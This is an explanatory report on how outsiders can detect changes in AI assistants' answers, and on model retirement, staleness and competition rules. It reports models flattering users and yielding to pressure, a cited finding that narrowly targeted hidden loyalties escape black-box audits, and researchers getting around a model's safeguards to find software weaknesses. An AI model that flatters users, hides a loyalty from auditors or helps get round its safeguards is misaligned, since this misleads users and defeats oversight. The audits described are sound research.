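Suppose the old version calls the reform a success in 50% of its answers, and an auditor wants to notice if the new version does so in 55%. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this kind of task as a statistical test that can go wrong in two ways, by reporting a change that never happened or by missing a real one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, which they call the significance level, and a 20% risk of missing a real change, which gives the test 80% power. The standard formula for the number of answers needed from each version is

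n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.55 and p is their average, 0.525. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. This gives

n = (1.384 + 0.594)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,565

The auditor therefore needs about 3,130 answers in total to check one stance. With only 100 from each version, the auditor would detect a real five-point rise about 11% of the time. Detecting a jump from 50% to 70% takes only 93 answers per version, while detecting a rise of two and a half points takes almost 6,300 per version.

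The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so ten replies within one conversation provide less evidence than ten replies from separate conversations. It also covers only one stance, so an auditor who used it to check 400 topics would expect about 20 false alarms even if nothing had changed. To keep the risk of any false alarm across all 400 topics to 5%, the auditor would need roughly 4,400 answers per version on each topic.

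### Detecting that something has changed

An auditor can count stances only after knowing which stance to count. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) compared whole replies instead. They had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions about a broad subject, such as religion or politics, and collected a batch of answers from the model they were testing. Then they altered its system prompt and collected a second batch. Software converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists in each batch, and measured how similar the two averages were. It then randomly shuffled the replies to each question between the batches many times. If the real batches were less alike than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference counted as a change.

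Some of the altered prompts gave the model a religion. Others made it believe a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this, and the questions were only about politics in general. Kröger and Barkett also inserted a conservative Christian outlook into the long prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4. Accuracy was between 95% and 100% in every experiment. Altogether, the test missed 10 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same.

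Those are excellent results, though an owner could write a much milder instruction than "you are a Christian". Harmless changes, such as a typing error in the system prompt, can also set off the test, so an alarm is a reason to read the replies but isn't evidence of slant by itself. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to prompts, so they don't know how well the method detects fine-tuning or a different choice of search results.

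An even cheaper method uses the probabilities a model assigns to its next word. About a quarter of the model services on OpenRouter will return some of these probabilities on request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning tends to change these probabilities even when the training is unrelated to the letter x. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

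Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same because the weights are public. When the team asked some of the providers about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The method can't distinguish a change in a model's slant from a change in hardware, and many of the 37 may have been routine maintenance. It is probably most useful for telling auditors when to run a more expensive test.

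Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked refusals, which are easier to interpret. Their system, AI Watchman, regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records when they refuse. It confirmed OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less often than GPT-4.1, and it also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion in early September, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing the drugs. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show why the refusals started. AI Watchman could also miss a model that repeats a passage correctly but gives a slanted answer when someone asks about the subject in their own words.

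### Comparing companies and releases

Outsiders can run a cheap test on every new release from every company. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, keeps a fixed, public set of questions for each behaviour and sends it to dozens of models. When the reply can be a single word, a simple program scores it. For longer replies, a person writes the scoring rules, several AI models apply them, and the person checks a sample. The tests that use only conversation cost a median of three cents per model.

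In one test, models answer 20 questions that each have two defensible answers, such as whether to rent or buy a home, and then answer them again with the user's preference and the word "right?" attached. This addition tended to make early models agree with the user more, and it makes recent ones agree less. The effect went from plus 4 percentage points to minus 28 across OpenAI's GPT models and from plus 7 to minus 32 across Anthropic's Claude models. In another test, a user pressures the model, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 gave in 23%.

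Testing models from many companies at once helps an auditor identify the cause of a change. If all the companies' models move in the same direction, the most likely causes are shared training methods or data, whereas a change in only one company's models suggests that the company did something. Auditors also need to keep the wording fixed, because in Parikh's results, replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by an average of 25 points, five times the change in the sample-size example.

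Testing political answers requires a more elaborate design, because a model may respond differently to different people. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. In most of them, the user revealed a randomly assigned political view through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored each position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda recorded refusals separately, and counted a reply as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either. Many users would consider such a reply fair, but it differs from taking a moderate position.

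Timoneda had saved 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February 2026 and compared them with 250 from Grok 4.3 in July. The table covers 150 answers per version for each kind of user, with three answers from each conversation.

| User's stated view | Grok 3: answers taking a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: answers taking a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
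| Strongly liberal | 34 | 9.24 | 44 | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 44 | 5.05 | 22 | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | – | 10 | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 20 | 1.90 | 50 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 2 | 0.00 | 24 | 0.83 |

Grok 3 gave strongly liberal answers to strongly liberal users, but Grok 4.3 did not. The newer version still shifted its answers towards the views of conservative users, and it answered them more often. A common scoring method, which counts refusals as a neutral 5, would have hidden most of this change. It gives the two versions similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72, because Grok 3 took a position in only 100 of its 750 answers and Grok 4.3 in 150. Among the answers that took a position, the average fell from 5.74 to 3.58.

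Some groups are tiny, and a single AI judge scored this comparison. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while training for something else. Nobody can repeat the February half of the test, because Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

### What can defeat a comparison

All five of these methods and the New York Times' test of Grok used the programming interface, or API, through which developers connect their own software to a model (except that Timoneda ran the three open-weight models locally). Automating questions through a consumer app is difficult and costly, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains, and a company's terms of service may forbid it. But the public mostly uses the app, whose answers can be quite different from the API's.

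Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, Grok 4's web version gave scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. About two weeks later it averaged 71 and hardly varied. The average through the API was 25 both times. Between the two tests, Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official documentation of one. By February 2026 the default model was Grok 4.1 Fast. It scored the claim at 75 through the API, but 13 of 15 replies on the web gave a 0 with no explanation. An auditor who used only the API would have missed the change in November, and in February would have reported high scores that web users were no longer getting. The study tested one claim in a small number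 of web conversations, but the differences are too large to be chance.

A larger study found smaller gaps. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine tests. Adding the circulating copies of the apps' system prompts barely narrowed the accuracy gap. The companies may have been running slightly different models in the apps and the APIs, but outsiders can't check this.

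Consumer apps and APIs differ in sources and tone as well as accuracy. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* found that the web version cited more news outlets with licensing agreements, while the API leaned towards encyclopedias and lesser-known sites. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that three of four models were more sycophantic in the consumer app than through the API. DeepSeek showed the reverse on one measure, with a rate of 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the app. Auditors therefore have no simple correction to apply to API results.

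Personalised answers cause a similar problem within the app. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API tests but for only 35% of these users. Timoneda simulated users with different politics and found that GPT-5.5's average position on abortion ranged from 8.40 with strongly liberal users to 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. If an owner changed what the model told only one of these groups, a test from a blank account might miss the change. Auditors can also simulate different users, but each type requires another set of conversations.

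The sample-size formula allows for random variation between answers, but not for conditions that affect a whole batch of answers. Chauvin and colleagues found that even the probabilities returned for the letter "x" fluctuated from one request to the next, partly because a provider processes many customers' requests together and sends them to different machines. An auditor should therefore compare a version with itself on several days before comparing it with its successor, so that ordinary variation between days isn't mistaken for a new policy.

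When a company retires a model version, the only evidence left is what people saved. Timoneda's archive preserved Grok 3's answers on abortion, but it can't show what Grok 3 would have said about hospital waiting times. Auditors therefore have to guess in advance which subjects will matter. Dai and colleagues took 401 of their topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are sensitive in China. That list is a sensible start, but it would probably miss a Canadian health reform. Fixed public questions also become less reliable over time, because they can end up in training data and an owner who knows them can make the model answer them well. Parikh recommends adding new questions alongside the old ones. Even so, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that narrowly targeted hidden loyalties can escape tests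 that only question the model.

### What voluntary disclosure adds

Companies can make an auditor's work easier by publishing their system prompts, notes on each release, and the rules they want a model to follow. They can also give selected auditors access to systems that the public can't see. The table shows what each measure would reveal about different kinds of change.

| Change | Published prompts | Published rules | Release notes | Access for auditors |
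|---|---|---|---|---|
| New line in the system prompt | Yes, if the published text is the live one | Only if the rules change too | Only if the company mentions it | Yes |
| Different choice of search results | No | Only if the rules change too | Only if the company mentions it | Yes, if access covers the search tool |
| New output filter | No | Only if the rules change too | Only if the company mentions it | Yes, if access covers the filter |
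| Fine-tuning towards a preferred answer | No | Only if the rules change too | Perhaps a new version, rarely the purpose | Yes, though the effect may be hard to find |
| Accidental side effect of fine-tuning | No | No | Only if the company has found it | Only if a test covers the subject |

A published prompt is most useful when the company copies it automatically from the running system. If employees update the public copy by hand, it may leave out changes the company didn't approve. Kröger and Barkett wanted to test their method on the altered prompt behind one of Grok's 2025 incidents, but xAI never published that prompt. Published prompts also help auditors locate a change. If the answers shift while the published prompt stays the same, the cause is probably in the weights, the search tool or a filter.

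OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Dated versions let anyone see when a rule changed, which can explain a shift in a model's answers that would otherwise look suspicious. The rules also give auditors a standard to test against. Under the Model Spec of December 2025, the model should not have an agenda, so critics can ask whether GPT-5.5's different answers to liberals and conservatives are consistent with that rule. However, Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post on political even-handedness explains how a model should treat users whose politics it has inferred. Published rules also describe only how a company wants its model to behave, so an owner who secretly trained a model to break them would have no reason to edit them.

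Auditors can use release notes to decide when to rerun their tests, but the notes are a poor record of how the answers changed, partly because the company may not know. Scarso and colleagues found that the web version of Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times to rate the pseudo-scientific claim, while a later version, Opus 4.6, rated it without objection. They knew of no public document that mentioned the difference. Both responses were defensible (Opus 4.6 gave the claim a low score of 15), and the change may well have been unintended.

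Auditors with privileged access can settle questions that outside testing cannot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues argue that researchers need to be able to alter one part of the system at a time. An auditor who could run the old weights with the new prompt, and then the new weights with the old prompt, could tell whether the weights or the prompt had changed the answers. Auditors could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if even one weight does. This would reveal an edit to a single obscure fact, but not which fact was edited.

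The auditor would still have to confirm that the file they inspected is the one the company uses to answer the public. Chauvin and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that could confirm this, but one method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a busy service. A faster method needs the provider's cooperation. A company can also end an auditor's voluntary access at any time, but it can't recall the copies that other people have made of its published prompts and rules.

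## When a model stops being updated or is withdrawn

If a company stops updating its model, the model's answers become less accurate as facts change, such as when a minister resigns or a hospital publishes new waiting times. The company can also replace the model or switch it off, sometimes because a government orders it to. What users lose depends on which part of the service stops.

| Event | What users still have | What they lose |
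|---|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed and retrieval stays current | Fresh answers whenever the software runs a search | Current answers to questions that don't trigger a search |
| The weights and retrieval both stop | Answers about things that haven't changed | Everything that happened later, usually without a warning |
| The company replaces one version with another | A model that usually has more recent knowledge | Familiar behaviour, and the chance to put an old question to the old version |
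| Access ends | Other companies' models, if there are any | The model's answers and any work that depends on it |

A replacement trained in the summer of 2026 could name Canada's new health minister without searching, but nobody could query the old version again to see how it described the previous minister's record.

### How quickly answers go out of date

Suppose 5% of the facts people ask about change each year, and every fact is equally likely to change. The share that a frozen model still gets right after n years is 0.95ⁿ, so the model is out of date on about 14% of the facts after three years and about 40% after ten.

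Facts change at very different speeds. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve categories, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. If an average of 5% of facts change each year, the share that a model gets wrong after three years depends on how those changes are spread. It would be about 14% if every fact were equally likely to change, but only 5% if the same facts changed every year and the rest never did. Any other mixture with the same average falls in between. Someone who asks mostly about politics or football will get far more outdated answers than someone who asks about chemistry.

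Tests on real questions show that models are less accurate about recent changes than about older ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which an official source had reversed its position, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. Without retrieval, the twelve models they tested were nearly perfect on medical reversals from years before training. On recent reversals, GPT-4o got 76% right, Claude Opus 4.5 87% and a small Qwen model 61%. The recent questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

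A user can't spot outdated answers by their tone. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models who held various posts, such as head of government or football coach. Llama 2, whose training data ends in September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, though the coach was Luis Enrique. Existing methods for detecting uncertainty or error did little better than chance at spotting such answers. But a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity rated an outdated fact as more likely to be outdated than a current one 83% to 95% of the time. An operator could use that signal to add a warning or start a search, but a user sees only the finished text.

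### What a web search can repair

Retrieval works very well when it finds a current page. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on four open-weight models, the models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. But a single outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, overturned 30% of the answers that Llama had got right without help and 37% of Qwen's. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, a newer model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

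Adding a date to the document helped only slightly. When the prompt stated exactly when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 test cases. Web pages rarely include that information; a 2025 article that names the health minister, for example, can't include the date she will leave.

These rates give a rough estimate of how often the model frozen for three years would still be wrong with retrieval. Suppose nine searches in ten return a current page and the tenth returns an outdated one. If the model follows 98% of the current pages, the 14% of facts it had wrong shrinks to about 1.7%. The outdated pages also introduce errors on facts it had right, at most another 3% or so, and fewer if many of those facts never had an older version. Retrieval therefore cuts the errors from 14% to roughly 2% to 5%.

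Searches can also go wrong in other ways. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested eight models on questions about current information over six days in January 2026, and the best averaged 46%. The models often relied on the short previews in the search results instead of opening an authoritative site. Those models are nearly a year old, and today's probably do better.

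The software also has to recognise when a question needs a search. Piryani and colleagues had six open-weight models classify questions by how soon their answers were likely to change. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best model chose the right category 40% of the time. A model that wrongly classifies a minister's name as unlikely to change may not look it up.

Even when an AI tool searches the web, it may use an old copy of a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up web pages, changed them and tracked what AI search tools did. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI stored the pages they fetched and reused them for other users, so a correction took between 30 minutes and a day or more to reach the answers. The answers didn't show how old the copy was. Such a delay could matter a lot on election night, though it hardly matters for a minister's name.

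### Grokipedia since April 2026

Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, is the clearest public case of an information source that stopped reviewing corrections. Grok used to review readers' suggested corrections, and in the first months it typically decided within about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 articles in the summer and found that decisions had fallen to practically zero after 25 April. On those articles, 13,002 suggestions were still waiting.

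DiResta and Robertson also checked whether xAI was changing the text outside the public queue. They compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after the halt, and none had changed. The article on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Nearly all the suggestions in their data were factual updates, and before the halt Grok had accepted 76.5% of those. At that rate, the queue held around 9,600 corrections that Grok would have accepted.

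xAI announced nothing. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether it had abandoned the project or was preparing a major revision. Koch and Posztos still described the reviews as halted in November, though they relied on the August findings. The record of earlier edits is unreliable as well. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted corrections as rejected, even where the articles seem to include them.

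People whose biographies contain errors have lost their only way to get them fixed. The halt also affects AI assistants, because even one with good retrieval can fetch a Grokipedia article that has been out of date since April. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant will sometimes drop a correct answer as a result.

### Why a company might stop updating

A company without rivals has less reason to improve its product, because much of what it would earn from a better one only replaces what it earns already. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist's assistant earns $10 billion a year, and a new model would cost $4 billion and raise that to $12 billion for the one year it is in service. The monopolist would spend $4 billion to gain $2 billion, so it keeps the old model. If a newcomer that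 earns nothing today spent the same $4 billion and won the market and $8 billion in profit, it would come out $4 billion ahead.

The argument holds only if the monopolist is safe from competition. If a newcomer is about to launch and would cut the monopolist's profit to $1 billion, the new model is worth $11 billion to the monopolist, so it will build it. A large company also gains more than a small one from a model that is cheaper to run, because it saves money on more answers. In 2026 the leading developers have strong rivals and keep releasing models, so the replacement effect is a warning about a possible future market. A monopolist in that market would probably keep its search tool running, since that costs little compared with a training run, but stop updating the weights.

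Insolvency would be more abrupt. A company that is short of money can postpone its next training run, but it has to pay for servers every month. Its creditors might sell the weights to a buyer who keeps the service going, perhaps with different instructions, or they might find no buyer. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion's personality on other services, according to research cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). A personality is easier to move than a model's knowledge when a user can describe that personality in a prompt.

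A model can also lose its sources if publishers let a licence expire or block the software that fetches their pages. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's software checks robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may read, while OpenAI's and xAI's software does not honour it. A publisher that wants to keep those two companies out has to use a stronger barrier, such as a login.

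The supply of new writing may shrink too, as people ask models instead of finding things out and publishing them. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, worked out what happens when each new model learns partly from text that the previous one wrote. Let φ be the share of facts that fresh human writing supplies in each round, and u the share of facts that change between rounds. If models copy each other perfectly, the share of facts that they get right settles at

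φ / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − u))

If 5% of facts change each round, a φ of 0.3 keeps 90% of answers up to date, and a φ of 0.1 keeps 69% up to date. If each round takes a year, a company with few fresh sources could release a new model every year and still end up with more outdated answers (31%) than a model frozen for three years (14%). Le tested a version of this equation by repeatedly training a small language model on 2,000 invented facts. For all but the most common facts, the equation's predictions were within three percentage points of the results on average. Frontier developers need not reach such high rates of outdated answers, because they filter their training text and can pay for fresh reporting.

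A court could order a developer to stop using text it had no right to copy, which would affect its later models. It could also order the developer to withdraw a model trained on that text, which would affect users at once. Developers or governments could also agree to limit how capable new models become. Developers could still keep an existing model up to date under such a limit, because they can fine-tune it on recent news or improve its search tool without making it more capable. If all further training were banned, they could give the model newer information only through the search tool.

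### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and most users lost access to the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, often as a companion, and 13% described work that depended on it. Many of the writers objected most to having no say. One wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the feelings of committed users and can't establish how common those feelings were.

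On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that is several hundred thousand people. The figure may also understate how many would have been content with GPT-4o, since most people use whatever model an app selects for them. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead on 13 February. A month later it also retired three GPT-5.1 models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

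OpenAI had reasons to replace GPT-4o beyond the cost of running old models. It had withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. A newer model is also usually better for someone who only wants a current fact, such as who the health minister is.

As with Grok 3, though, outsiders can no longer query the version that the public used. Developers can still pay to use some versions of GPT-4o, but Wu found that the most recent fixed version dates from November 2024. OpenAI removed the later, continually updated version from its developer service on 17 February 2026 without offering a fixed copy. Even while GPT-4o was available, selecting it did not guarantee that it would answer, because from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive conversation.

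### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

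The US government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to suspend access to Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, David Sacks defended the order by saying that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety, and Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

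The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. A withdrawn model can therefore return changed, and in this case Anthropic said what it had changed and why.

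The order was unrelated to what Fable 5 told people about politics or history, and it had little effect on public knowledge. The model was three days old, and users could switch to ChatGPT, Gemini or an older Claude. But a decision in Washington cut off access within hours, even for a Canadian with no connection to the dispute. If most people had relied on Fable 5, the same order would have removed their main source of answers for nineteen days.

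It is also hard to predict when this might happen again. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's new approach as effectively a licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### What a fixed version is good for

A halt in updates can be useful, because a fixed version can be cited like a particular edition of a book, and a reader with access to it can repeat the question. Koch and Posztos relied on this when they used one fixed version of a classifier to score Grokipedia's February and November biographies. If the classifier had changed in between, they could not have told whether a difference in scores came from Grokipedia or from the classifier.

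Acemoglu and colleagues proved that slower updating can also help a society learn. In Le's experiments, models that began each round with the previous model's weights kept more of their knowledge when the facts stayed the same, but repeated more outdated answers when the facts changed.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by offering a current version for people who want up-to-date answers and dated versions for people who want to check earlier answers. Developers can already rent dated versions of some models, but running them costs money, and the company decides when to stop.

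### Keeping the old weights

Storing a retired model is much cheaper than running it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any later model it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Its reasons for keeping the weights include research on past models, users who value a particular model, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

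In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise, which went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs, but he also wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company has since retired that model, on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

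Anthropic's commitment protects model weights from deletion while the company survives, but it does not cover insolvency or entitle a historian or a court to query a stored model. The weights alone would not be enough to reproduce an old answer. That would also require the system prompt, the filters and the pages the search tool returned that day, none of which the commitment mentions.

Open weights give a stronger guarantee, because no bankruptcy, retirement notice or change of policy can alter a copy on someone else's machine. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, so a government might make an open-weight model harder to run even though it can't recall existing copies. The guarantee also covers only the model as published, which goes out of date unless somebody fine-tunes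 it or connects it to a search tool.

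## Rules and institutions for keeping public knowledge plural

A rule can protect public knowledge by making people less dependent on one model, limiting its owner's power to change or neglect it, or helping users correct its errors. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 were written for search engines, social networks or dangerous technology, so they fit AI assistants unevenly.

| Remedy | Condition it acts on | Position in December 2026 |
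|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Dependence | In force, but only for acquisitions |
| Rules on defaults and access to data | Dependence | US remedies under appeal, EU measures due in 2027 |
| Plurality review by attention share | Dependence | Partly in force in Europe |
| Disclosure and access for researchers | Power to change, lack of correction | EU duties for ChatGPT due in January 2027 |
| Keeping old versions | Lack of correction | Voluntary |
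| Limits on government orders | Power to change | Strong in US law, largely untested for AI |
| Public and open models | Dependence, lack of correction | Available, but much less popular than ChatGPT |
| Support for news and reference works | Lack of correction | UK publishers can opt out, but have no right to payment |

### Buying rivals and buying defaults

Merger law limits dependence by stopping a company from buying its competitors. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. When firms with market shares a and b merge, the index rises by

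(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

ChatGPT had 46.4% of assistant users in May 2026. If OpenAI bought an assistant with 1.1%, the index would rise by 2 × 46.4 × 1.1 = 102 points, so the agencies would presume harm from almost any such purchase. A developer close to bankruptcy could argue that its users will lose the service anyway. The guidelines allow this argument only if the developer has looked for a less harmful buyer. A buyer without an assistant of its own would keep a separate source of answers in use.

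ChatGPT grew mainly by attracting users, which merger law doesn't restrict. A court can break up a company that illegally protected a monopoly, but US enforcers have lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for placement, but he banned exclusive deals and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. He extended the ban to Google's Gemini assistant to prevent the company from repeating the strategy with AI.

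Both sides appealed and asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Federal enforcers want the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue in their brief that Google could otherwise use the proceeds of its illegal conduct to buy the next set of defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

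Google's reply is persuasive about people who compare several services and choose Google, but weaker about someone who asks Gemini about the health minister because the phone's manufacturer put Gemini on the home screen. Even if the states win, Google can still put Gemini on its own phones and in its own search engine without paying anyone.

### Britain's rules for Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct, without first proving that it broke the law. The CMA gave Google this status in general search in October 2025.

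Publishers had complained that they could not keep their work out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from its search results. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) now lets them keep material that Google collects for search out of its AI products, and Google may not lower their ordinary search ranking in response. The rule covers training, the use of pages as sources for an answer, and fine-tuning, which the CMA added after publishers warned that Google could use it to get around the rule. Google must also credit publishers clearly in its AI search features and give users a way to reach the original. Google plans to offer the new controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

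The rule helps users correct a wrong answer, because it protects independent sources and makes them easier to find. But a publisher that opts out removes its reporting from the answers. If the publishers with the best health reporting opt out, Google's summary of the waiting-time reform will rely on the publishers that remain. The CMA expects that being able to opt out will help publishers negotiate paid deals, which would bring their reporting back. It has not required Google to pay, though, and planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on payment terms, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026).

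The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective, non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. It also requires Google to give businesses advance notice of significant changes to its ranking. This notice rule comes close to a legal duty to disclose changes in an AI system's answers, but it exists for the businesses that Google ranks, not for readers. It also doesn't cover a change to a model's weights that doesn't affect the ranking.

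In September, the CMA (2026) also proposed making it easier to choose a search provider on Android phones and in Chrome. It was still analysing responses in late October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). All these rules apply to Google, but the most popular AI assistant belongs to OpenAI.

### Opening Google's phones and search data in Europe

The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. In July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* that Google Search illegally favoured Google's own shopping, flight and hotel services in its rankings.

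The same month, the Commission imposed two sets of measures meant to keep Google from gaining a similar advantage in AI. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that Google must give rival assistants the same access to Android features as its own, and share search data that only it can collect at scale. The Android measures cover 11 features, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026) reports that data sharing starts in January 2027 and users should see the Android changes from July, though the courts can still review both decisions.

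Rival search engines and chatbots will get daily records of Google searches for five years, at prices based on cost. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google tried and failed to have more than 90% of the unique queries removed. Unusual queries are especially useful to small rivals, which have little data of their own on obscure subjects. The public also has few other sources on those subjects. But an unusual query can reveal who typed it, so the Commission requires Google to anonymise the data. The measure's value to rivals will depend on how much detail remains.

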